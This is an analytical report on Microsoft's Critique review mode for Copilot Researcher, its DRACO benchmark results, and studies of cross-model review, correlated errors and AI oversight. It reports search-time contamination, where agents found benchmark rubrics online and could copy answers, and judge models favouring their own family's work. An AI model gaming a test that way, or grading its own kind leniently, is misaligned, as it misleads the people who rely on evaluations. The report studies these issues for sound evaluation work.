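On DRACO, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 18 points below Perplexity's best system. But on *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark that tests professional research, o3 covered more of what the tasks required than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research did. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the Perplexity systems were different, and *DRBench Pro* cautions that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for model versions, settings and metrics. They do suggest that Perplexity's lead on DRACO shouldn't be taken as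 a general ranking of the two companies.

The conflict of interest matters less for Critique, because Perplexity gained nothing by making a reviewed report from Microsoft's Researcher score higher than an unreviewed one.

### What DRACO doesn't test

DRACO scores only the finished report, so it can't show how much each part of a system contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.7% with basic tools and 67.2% inside Perplexity's agent, so Perplexity's search and coordinating software added about 20 points to the same model's score. With Opus 4.6, the difference was about 11 points. To measure what a reviewing model contributes, a tester has to run the same system with and without the review and change nothing else.

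The score also combines qualities that a reader might want to judge separately. Perplexity's best system scored 90.3% for presentation but only 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. Harvard's D3 research institute points out that non-specialists find errors hardest to detect in polished, well-structured output. An agent that writes well can therefore seem more reliable than its accuracy score justifies.

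All DRACO tasks are in English and involve only text. *CompareDR* covers English and Chinese but has only 40 tasks. Each DRACO task is a single request, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent responds when the user questions a finding or asks for a revision.

Repeating a DRACO test later is difficult even with the same judge, because the agents search the live web, where pages change and disappear. *DR³-Eval* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to be reproducible for this reason. Its judge gives marks from 1 to 10 instead of checking yes-or-no criteria. This leaves more room to reward an unexpected insight, but a developer learns less about what to fix from a mark of 6 than from a list of unmet criteria.

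DRACO's tasks and rubrics are also public. A developer could tune an agent to them, and an agent might find a rubric while searching the web. Anthropic publishes lists of the websites it blocked to prevent this kind of leak in two other benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, but describes no such block for DRACO.

For Researcher's customers, DRACO's most important omission is probably their own files. Its tasks rely on public sources such as company filings, official statistics and news reports, but Researcher often cites emails too. A high DRACO score doesn't show whether an agent can recognize an outdated email, or whether a reviewing model would catch the error if the agent didn't.

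## How much did the review improve Researcher's reports?

Claude's review probably added a little under three points out of 100 to Researcher's DRACO score, judging by Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique. Microsoft published less detail about that comparison than about the 13.8% higher DRACO score it used to promote Critique. The 13.8% is Researcher's lead over a Perplexity product, so it doesn't measure how much Researcher improved.

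### A lead over Perplexity

Microsoft ran Researcher with Critique on all 100 DRACO tasks, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, and averaged the scores over five runs per question. Researcher scored 57.4. The best system in Perplexity's original results, its own agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 50.4 with the same judge. The lead is therefore 7.0 points, and as a percentage of Perplexity's score it is:

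7.0 ÷ 50.4 ≈ 13.9%

Gauravanand gives 13.88% and names Perplexity's agent as the comparison. In its main post, Microsoft wrote only that "Researcher now scores 13.8% higher", just after describing Critique. This reads most naturally as saying that Researcher had improved by 13.8%, though a careful reader could work out the comparison from the chart below it. GeekWire reported that the multi-model approach "has led to a 13.8% improvement", but added that this put Researcher ahead of other companies' tools.

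The same lead in points is also a larger percentage when the judge gives low scores, as GPT-5.2 does. The same Perplexity system scored 70.5 with Gemini-3-Pro as judge, and a 7-point lead over that would be 9.9%. The lead in points could also change with a different judge. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, Perplexity's agent scored 7.1 points higher with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which is almost exactly Microsoft's lead over Perplexity. When Gemini-3-Pro was the judge, the difference between those two versions was 3.3 points.

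Gauravanand reports a standard error of 1.90 points. If this applies to the lead, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.3 to 10.7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. But gauravanand doesn't explain what the standard error covers, and Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the DRACO paper, in which Zhong and colleagues give only an average for this judge. If the 1.90 covers only the variation in Researcher's scores, the lead is less certain. Adding an equal and independent error for Perplexity would widen the interval to about 1.7 to 12.3 points.

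The "five independent runs" are also ambiguous. Microsoft may have had Researcher write five reports on each question, or had GPT-5.2 grade a single report five times. Zhong and colleagues did the latter in their main test, and Microsoft followed their protocol. Repeated grading measures how consistent the judge is, but not how much Researcher's reports vary when it repeats the research.

### Researcher with and without Critique

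To measure the review itself, Microsoft compared Researcher with Critique against Researcher with a single model, using the same judge. The gains on DRACO's four axes were:

| Axis | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 |
| Presentation quality | 3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |
| Citation quality | Statistically significant, but the post's text gives no figure |

Gauravanand lists the gains from largest to smallest and leaves out citation quality, so the citation gain was presumably below 2.58 points. The text also omits the single-model version's overall score. Subtracting that score from 57.4 would have shown directly how much Critique added.

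Without it, the answer depends on what the axis gains mean. Zhong and colleagues score each axis separately from 0 to 100. If Microsoft did the same, the overall gain would be roughly an average of the four axis gains, with factual accuracy counting most because it has about half the criteria. Weighting each axis by its share of the criteria would give an overall gain of 2.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the citation gain.

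The other possibility is that Microsoft split the overall score into four parts, and each gain is the number of points an axis added to that score. The overall gain would then be the sum of the four. The three published gains add up to 8.95 points, and the citation gain would bring the sum to at most about 11.5.

| | If the axes are separate scores | If the axes are parts of a total |
|---|---|---|
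| Gain from Critique | About 2.5 to 2.8 points | About 9 to 11.5 points |
| Single-model Researcher's score | About 55 | About 46 to 48 |
| Position against Perplexity's 50.4 | Already more than 4 points ahead | 2 to 4.5 points behind |

On the first reading, Researcher was already ahead of Perplexity before Critique was added, and Critique contributed well under half of the 7.0-point lead. On the second, Researcher was behind Perplexity, and Critique moved it ahead.

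The first is more likely, both because it follows the DRACO paper's method and because the second would require an implausibly large improvement in presentation. Presentation has only 14% of the criteria, so to add 3.04 points to the total, its own score must have risen by more than 20 points out of 100. Deep research agents already tend to do well on presentation, which leaves little room for that. Still, Microsoft could settle the matter by publishing one number.

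Whichever reading is right, the review very probably raised the scores. Microsoft compared the two versions task by task with a paired t-test and found p-values below 0.0001 on every axis. Gains so large and consistent would be very rare if the review made no difference. Gauravanand doesn't say whether both versions started from the same GPT drafts. If they did, only the review could explain the difference in scores. If GPT researched each question separately for each version, some of the difference on any one task would come from GPT finding better or worse sources, though much of that should average out over 100 tasks.

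Critique scored higher across DRACO's ten domains, and the gain was statistically significant in eight. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" questions (p = 0.16), which ask for a fact that is hard to find. Gauravanand attributes both exceptions to high variance. With 100 tasks spread over ten domains, each domain may have had too few tasks to detect a small gain.

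Another possible explanation for the needle questions is that GPT never found the obscure fact, so Claude could improve everything else in the report and still miss what the user wanted. The academic result is harder to explain this way. Academic rubrics have more citation criteria than rubrics in any other domain, so a reviewer that insists on precise citations should have had plenty to improve.

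### What did the reports gain?

An average task has about 20 positive criteria for factual accuracy. If each axis is scored separately and its criteria have equal weight, a gain of 2.58 points would mean about one extra expected fact in every two reviewed reports. The gain in breadth and depth would mean one extra criterion met in every four.

Gauravanand interprets the accuracy gain as evidence that Critique challenges weak claims and enforces precision. DRACO is badly suited to showing this, because very few of its accuracy criteria penalise false statements. Claude would raise the accuracy score by adding a missing fact or correcting a wrong figure if the rubric includes it, but usually not by deleting an unsupported claim, even though that is a large part of what Microsoft says the reviewer is for. The accuracy gain could therefore understate Claude's value as a fact-checker, or it could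 come mainly from Claude filling gaps, with little fact-checking.

Claude's revision improved presentation slightly more than accuracy. The gain in presentation is welcome, but as Harvard D3 pointed out, polish can make errors harder to spot.

The gain in citation quality is the hardest to assess. Gauravanand doesn't say how many citations Claude corrected. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing deep research benchmarks don't check whether the web addresses in a report exist, so a higher citation score on DRACO doesn't rule out invented links.

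*DeepResearch Bench* gets closer to what a reader needs because it includes a check of whether the cited page supports the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Those results concern earlier products, but they give some reason to think Claude might be good at checking citations. Running the same check on Researcher's reports before and after Claude's review would test Microsoft's promise of "citation integrity" much more directly than DRACO does.

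### Did it have to be Claude?

Microsoft's comparison shows the effect of adding a review by Claude. It can't show whether a review by GPT would have worked as well. GPT may miss its own mistakes, as people often do when they proofread their own writing, but it might also catch many of them when asked to read the finished draft critically. Microsoft would need several more versions of the test to separate these effects:

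| Comparison | What it would show | Published by Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT's draft, with and without Claude's review | Whether Claude's review helps | Yes, as gains on each axis |
| GPT's draft, reviewed by Claude or by GPT | Whether a different company's model reviews better | No |
| Claude working alone in Researcher, against Critique | Whether the reports need GPT at all | No |
| GPT alone with as much extra computing as the review uses, against Critique | Whether a review is a better use of that computing than more research | No |

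Claude working alone would be an especially useful comparison. If Claude alone scored 57 in Researcher, Critique's gain might just reflect a stronger model improving a weaker one's draft, and a customer could get nearly the same quality by choosing Claude alone. If it scored 52, the combination would look much more valuable. Researcher already lets users choose Claude, so Microsoft could run this test with little extra work.

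The closest available evidence comes from OpenRouter. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, describes a system that gives a question to several models at once. Each model does its own research. A judge model then sets out where their answers agree, where they conflict and what they miss, and a model uses this analysis to write the final answer. OpenRouter tested the system on DRACO with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grading the reports:

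| Models doing the research | Final answer written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6 |

Combining two runs of Opus 4.8 raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing one of those runs with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. Roughly three-quarters of the total gain therefore came without a second company's model. The other 2.1 points may not all be due to mixing different models, because GPT-5.5 alone scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 alone.

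OpenRouter has a commercial interest in showing that customers should combine models, and Thomas presents the results as evidence for model diversity. The run that paired Opus with itself weakens that case, and OpenRouter deserves credit for publishing it.

The result applies only partly to Critique. OpenRouter's system does the research twice, so the final writer has two sets of sources, whereas Claude in Critique starts from one finished draft. Two runs of one model can also find different sources by chance, which helps a combined report but doesn't help a reviewer notice a mistake. Still, the experiment shows why Microsoft needed to test a version in which GPT reviewed GPT. Without that comparison, Microsoft's results provide very little evidence about whether the second model should come from another company.

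The comparison should also account for how much computing each system used. Zhong and colleagues published the time and tokens for the systems they tested. Perplexity's best system took about four minutes per task, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research took about 30. Microsoft published no such figures for its test of Researcher, but its general estimate for highly complex questions, made before Critique, was 10 to 45 minutes. If Researcher took that long on DRACO, it ran for several times as long as Perplexity's agent and scored seven points higher.

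### How fair was the comparison with rivals?

Microsoft did well to use a benchmark that another company had designed, run all 100 tasks, and apply the published grading protocol. Gauravanand also stresses that GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper. This makes 57.4 more impressive than it looks beside the scores above 80 on Steel.dev's leaderboard, which came from a different judge. But a strict judge marks down everyone's reports, so strictness doesn't make the comparison fairer. It doesn't make the judge more accurate either. A judge can be strict because it fails to recognise correct answers, and the protocol ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, which could make such mistakes more likely.

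An OpenAI judge might favour reports that another OpenAI model drafted, but the DRACO results show little sign of this. GPT-5.2 rated OpenAI's o3 Deep Research slightly below Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Gemini-3-Pro had rated o3 higher. A bias towards GPT's writing would also probably lower Critique's scores relative to single-model Researcher, because Claude rewrites the GPT draft. The same bias could help Researcher against Perplexity's agent, which ran on Claude.

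The age of the rival scores is a bigger problem. Microsoft copied its competitors' scores from the February paper instead of testing their products again. About seven weeks is a long time for products that change this quickly, and OpenAI's o3 entry was already nine months old. Researcher's 25.7-point lead over it shows how far the field had moved, but gives almost no indication of how Researcher compared with the research tools OpenAI's customers could use in March 2026. Gauravanand openly states that the rival results came from the paper, but still says Critique delivers "best in class" research quality. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Critique beat the systems tested in February.

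Researcher could also have found the grading rubric online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent with web search can find a page containing the test question and its answer, and copy the answer instead of working it out. When OpenRouter first ran its DRACO tests, its models found the rubric through ordinary searches, so OpenRouter blocked the pages that hosted it and published only results obtained after the block.

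Perplexity presumably tested the February systems before it released the rubrics, while Microsoft probably tested Researcher afterwards. Gauravanand doesn't mention blocking any pages. There is no evidence that Researcher found the rubrics, but if it did, this would have inflated Researcher's lead over Perplexity. It would have mattered less for the comparison with single-model Researcher, since GPT could search in both versions.

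Critique may also have had an advantage because the rubric in Claude's instructions covers much the same qualities as DRACO's. Some of the overlap is innocent, since any sensible checklist for research reports would cover these points, and Microsoft may have written its own before DRACO came out. But a reviewer using such a checklist will tend to make changes that raise DRACO scores, whether or not a particular reader wants them. This is more of a concern for the gains in breadth and citations than for the gain in factual accuracy, because Claude can't tell from a general instruction to be accurate which 20 facts an expert put in DRACO's rubric.

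### Independent tests

By early December 2026, nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a test of Critique. Some comparisons of deep research agents published that year left Researcher out. For example, TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (October 2026) described a test in which Mikah Sargent asked four agents, none of them Copilot, about installing a heat pump in a house in Sacramento. Limited access is one likely reason, since Microsoft requires a Copilot licence and a place in the Frontier program.

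The available outside opinions can't replace a test. Berry's view that the multi-model modes might make first drafts more reliable is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. One commenter under Microsoft's launch post went much further, saying that Copilot was evolving into "decision-grade intelligence", but reported no results.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) is a reason to be cautious about that phrase. It tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 70 consulting tasks and concluded that they could not yet reliably do the decision-grade research that consultants' clients pay for. Researcher wasn't in this test either, and a review might have helped it. The results also show why an average score is a poor measure of a reviewer's value. OpenAI's o3 had the best average because it had fewer serious failures, scoring zero on 35 criteria, compared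 with 62 for Claude and 74 for Gemini. But Gemini produced the best report on more tasks than either of the others.

A reviewer is most useful to a business if it prevents the worst reports, such as one that recommends vans that can't finish their route. An average gain of three points could mean that Claude made every report slightly better, or that it left most of them unchanged and greatly improved a few very bad ones. Microsoft has not published the scores for individual tasks, so we can't tell which happened.

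An organisation in the Frontier program could run its own comparison. Harvard D3 advises businesses choosing a research agent to define success in advance, test the agent on representative work and decide how they will know when it is wrong. To test Critique, staff could take questions they already know the answers to, run each with GPT alone and with Critique, and mark the reports without knowing which method produced them.

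Staff would need many questions to measure a small average gain. If the difference in scores between the two versions had a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, a trial with 30 questions would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, as large as the gain that Critique probably achieved on DRACO. Such a trial would be better for finding serious mistakes. Staff could count these in GPT's reports and in the reviewed ones, and check whether the reviewed reports contained any new ones.

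## When does a second model catch more errors?

Claude's review gives GPT's draft a second pass, by a reviewer that probably starts outside the conversation that produced the draft and that comes from another developer. Each of these three differences could improve a report, but only the last requires a second company's model. GPT could also reread its own draft or review it in a new conversation, but Microsoft published no test of either.

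A second pass can help because a language model writes from beginning to end. When it writes the opening summary of a report on delivery vans, the later sections don't exist yet. A model that rereads the finished draft can catch a mismatch between the 40% saving in the summary and the 25% implied by a table further down.

A fresh conversation can help because a model tends to stick with what it has already written. If GPT treated a dealer's blog as reliable early on, that judgment stays in its conversation and influences what it writes later. A reviewer that sees only the draft has to assess the blog for itself.

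A model from another developer can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose GPT's draft contains 10 false claims, all of which GPT rates as true. If Claude also rates one of them as true, it can catch up to nine. If it rates six as true, it can catch at most four from its own knowledge, however carefully it reads. Researchers call two models' errors correlated when the models tend to go wrong on the same items.

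### How much does a second pass achieve alone?

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered prompts from a writing benchmark and then revised its answers. The researchers varied only the feedback, keeping the original answers and the revising model the same. The original answers scored 72.33 on average.

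| Feedback given to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, just a chance to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of some other answer | 0.55 |
| A critique by a much larger general-purpose model | 1.49 |
| A critique by a small model trained to help this particular writer | 2.78 |

The larger general-purpose model is the closest of these to Claude's role in Critique. Its critiques improved the answers by 1.49 points, but about two-thirds of that gain was available without any critique. The proportion could be quite different for Critique, because Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the GPT models in Copilot and these were writing tasks rather than cited research. Still, some of the gain that Microsoft measured may well come from the second pass itself rather than from Claude.

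### Claude's work, reviewed by Claude and by GPT

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the most direct test of a second developer's model, reverses the roles in Critique. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean texts (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each, including a false fact, a contradiction and a missing part. Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed the texts in 900 sessions. Song discarded 44 sessions that had failed or had doubtful records.

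Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports 10 problems and finds 3 of the 5 planted errors has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 40%. Reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious raises recall but lowers precision, so it doesn't guarantee a good score. The average F1 scores, in percent, were:

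| Reviewer | Knew the original request | Saw only the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| Claude, in a new conversation | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| Claude, in the conversation where it wrote the text | 27.1 | – |
| Claude, looking a second time in that conversation | 21.7 | – |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude reviewing in a new session (32.3% against 28.6%) was not statistically significant. The difference between Claude reviewing in a new session and in the original one was not significant either. But when Claude reviewed twice in the original session, its second review scored significantly lower than a single review in a new one. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which supplied the data on Claude's self-reviews, also found that a second review worked better in a new session than in the same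 one.

The case for using a second developer's model looks stronger when the findings of two reviews are combined. In the runs Song compared, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found only 64 (42.7%), a significant difference.

In the same experiment, a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song therefore also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 29 texts where no session had failed. They found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports adding a strong second reviewer, but doesn't show whether that reviewer should come from another developer.

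The Claude and GPT reviews also overlapped more than independent reviews would have. Together they found 85 errors, whereas independent reviews would have found about 96. Some planted errors were probably hard for any model to detect.

#### Documents, code and missing parts

On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored a much higher F1 than Claude (42.1% against 24.5%), and every review by an outside model beat every kind of self-review. On code, Claude scored higher, with 40.7% against 37.2%. A Researcher report has more in common with a tutorial than with code, so these results are moderately encouraging for Critique, although Song didn't test the differences for significance.

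In Song's test, missing parts were much harder to find than false facts. When GPT-5.4 knew the request, it found 58% of the false facts but only 21% of the missing parts. Claude, in a new conversation, found 48% and 19%. Critique asks its reviewer to judge completeness as well as accuracy.

A reviewer from another developer isn't always worth having. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast model, scored below a fresh Claude session whether or not it was given the request. Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers to such gaps, and in 136 of those the review claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. These counts are rough because Song classified the false alarms by keyword and didn't check the results. In Critique, the equivalent would be Claude deleting a true statement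 about a product that its training data didn't cover.

#### What the experiment leaves open

Claude planted the errors itself, so they were mostly statements it could already identify as false. The errors most likely to slip past a self-review are those Claude would judge to be true, and these were largely missing from the 150. A second developer's model could therefore be more useful on real drafts than it was here.

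Other features of the test may have favoured GPT. The scoring program compared the reviewers' descriptions with Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Nobody checked the matching by hand. The pairing that reached 56.7% was also among the best available. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison with published data from an older benchmark, adding a different model made no detectable difference.

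The reviewers listed problems but didn't fix them, so the study didn't test whether their corrections would have been right. Song also tested news checking, which is closer to Researcher's work, but on only 12 articles. GPT-5.4 found 77% of the known errors over three reviews of each article, and Claude found 56%. Precision was below 16% for every reviewer, so an editor who acted on every complaint would have made many needless changes.

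### Do GPT and Claude make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

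Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, which supports Microsoft's choice of a second supplier, but the effect was small. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 percentage points. Choosing a reviewer therefore involves a trade-off, because the most capable reviewers tend to share more of a capable drafter's mistakes.

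Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two accurate models will agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar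 accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

#### Evidence from 2026 models

These results have held up on newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers to a prompt. On a set of 400 pairs, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

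Roughly, if two models are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the items that the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 8%. The case in which Claude shares six of GPT's ten mistaken beliefs is therefore plausible, although choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a report.

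Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the number is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models above, this comes to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. The same overlap makes matching reports from GPT and Claude in Council weaker evidence than two independent opinions that agree.

Changing the developer made little difference in this experiment. On the same 400 pairs, leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were nearly independent (0.07) only between leading models and small open ones. But the small models chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so this independence doesn't make them good reviewers. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the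 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

Two other papers from 2026 support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine models from seven families was not meaningfully better than its best single member at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.82 between the errors in GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasts are a poor guide to reviewing, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

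A second model may not catch more errors even if it is a different type of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who supplied the right answers didn't always agree.

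#### Sources can break the overlap

Most of these tests required a short answer or a simple choice. A research report can contain other kinds of errors. For example, GPT might copy a number from the wrong row of a table. Claude won't necessarily make the same mistake, and it can catch GPT's by checking the table, whatever it believes about the subject.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce false statements, distinguishes methods that rely on a model's memory from those that look up evidence. In the first kind, a model criticises its own draft or answers checking questions separately from it. In RARR, which is of the second kind, the system looks up evidence for the claims in a draft and revises the unsupported ones. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief that the drafter and the reviewer share. If the sources contradict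 five of the six mistaken beliefs that Claude shares with GPT, Claude can catch up to 9 errors by opening the sources, compared with up to 4 without them.

Whether Claude can open GPT's sources may therefore matter more than whether it comes from Anthropic, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed it.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

A reviewer can also miss errors because it is biased towards writing like its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to theirs. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy. They didn't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because it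 is hard to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

Some of this bias comes from shared mistakes rather than favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Hiding the author's identity wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake regardless of which model wrote the answer.

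Newer models may still favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it worse.

The size of the bias seems to depend on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models judging short stories only slightly favoured stories written by models from their own family.

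These findings are a reason for Microsoft not to have GPT review its own drafts. But Critique may only move the bias to a later step. If Claude is biased toward its own wording or reading of the evidence, it could replace a sound passage by GPT with a worse one.

### When a review makes the work worse

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) counted both the damage and the repairs that resulted from review. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. A reviewer then accepted each solution or rejected it with a written criticism, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

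| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The self-reviewer caught the most errors but was too harsh on its own work, rejecting a third of the correct answers. The outside reviewer caught fewer errors, but its objections were nearly always right, and the resulting revisions fixed 12 wrong answers without breaking any correct ones. With only 100 problems, its final lead over self-review, 64 to 58, could be chance, but the difference in how often the two rejected correct answers could not. The outside reviewer differed from the solver in ability as well as model family, so Tanveer's result, like Song's, doesn't show that the difference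 in family caused the improvement.

Self-review did little harm only because the solver usually kept its correct answers despite bad criticism. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, and the solver changed three of them, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong ones, self-review would have ended with 43 correct answers, nine fewer than with no review.

In Critique, Claude edits the draft itself, so GPT cannot ignore a mistaken objection. A reviewer that edits directly therefore needs to be right more often than one that only gives advice, even if this means leaving some doubtful claims unchanged.

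#### Lost content in revised reports

Revising a research report can also damage parts that had nothing wrong with them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five deep research agents to revise their own reports. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but they also dropped or weakened 16 to 28% of the content their first versions had covered.

In one test, Chen and colleagues told the agents only to reflect on their reports and revise them. Just one agent's coverage improved noticeably. For Perplexity's Sonar agent, the share of cited claims that the cited pages supported fell by more than 55 percentage points on each of three sets of questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini agent, it fell by 2 to 10 points. Better instructions and a separate component for revising did not solve the problem.

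These agents were older than the models in Critique and were revising their own reports. At least one of the five, LangChain's open agent, also repeats its planning and research and rewrites the whole report at each revision, according to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026). A reviewer that edits GPT's existing text should lose less. Microsoft's own results also suggest that Claude added more than it lost, since the reports improved on every axis of DRACO.

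A net gain can hide losses. If Claude adds five useful facts to a draft and drops two, a benchmark score rises, but a reader who needed one of the dropped facts is worse off. Microsoft published only the net result. *Training-Free Interventions* recommends that tests of revision report both the newly supported claims and whether the revision kept the original's supported content.

The draft can mislead its reviewer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), language models saw other models' answers and could then change their own. They gave up right answers when the others were unanimously wrong much more readily than they fixed wrong answers when the others were unanimously right. They also moved towards any answer with an authority label, right or wrong. GPT's draft is a single confident, detailed and heavily cited document rather than a panel of answers, but reading it might still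 lead Claude to drop a justified doubt.

### Better instructions and trained critics

A better prompt can improve a reviewer, as can the choice of developer. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on scientific manuscripts containing 145 known errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Changing only the prompt nearly doubled the detection rate, so Claude's rubric in Critique could matter a good deal. The higher rate was still poor, and the result shows how easily a model can write a plausible review without checking much.

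Training a reviewer for the job can also help. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a small critic model when it identified a real weakness, the writer model acted on the criticism, and the text improved on that point. They then trained the writer on revisions guided by the critic and tested it on research reports. The untrained writer covered 71.9% of the key points a good report should include. Coverage rose to 73.5% with criticism from a general-purpose model about 15 times the critic's size, and to 75.2% with the trained critic. It reached 76.1% when they alternated between training the critic and training the writer.

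Larger critics wrote criticism that looked better, but this didn't reliably lead to better revisions. The trained critic worked best with the model it was trained to help. In the writing tests, that model's score rose by 3.63 points with a critic trained for it and by 2.29 points with a critic trained for a different model.

Claude does the rewriting itself, so it doesn't have to explain its criticism to GPT. But its reviews might still improve if its instructions described GPT's tendencies. If GPT often buries contrary evidence near the end of a report, as in the invented draft about vans, Microsoft could instruct Claude to check there first. Microsoft would have to update such instructions whenever it replaced either model.

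### Can a reviewed report earn too much trust?

A second model's review can leave readers worse off even if it reduces the number of errors in a report, because people who know the report has been checked may check less of it themselves. Song names this over-reliance as a risk and notes that even the best pair of reviews in the main experiment missed more than 40% of the planted errors. Newer models' work still needs checking too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

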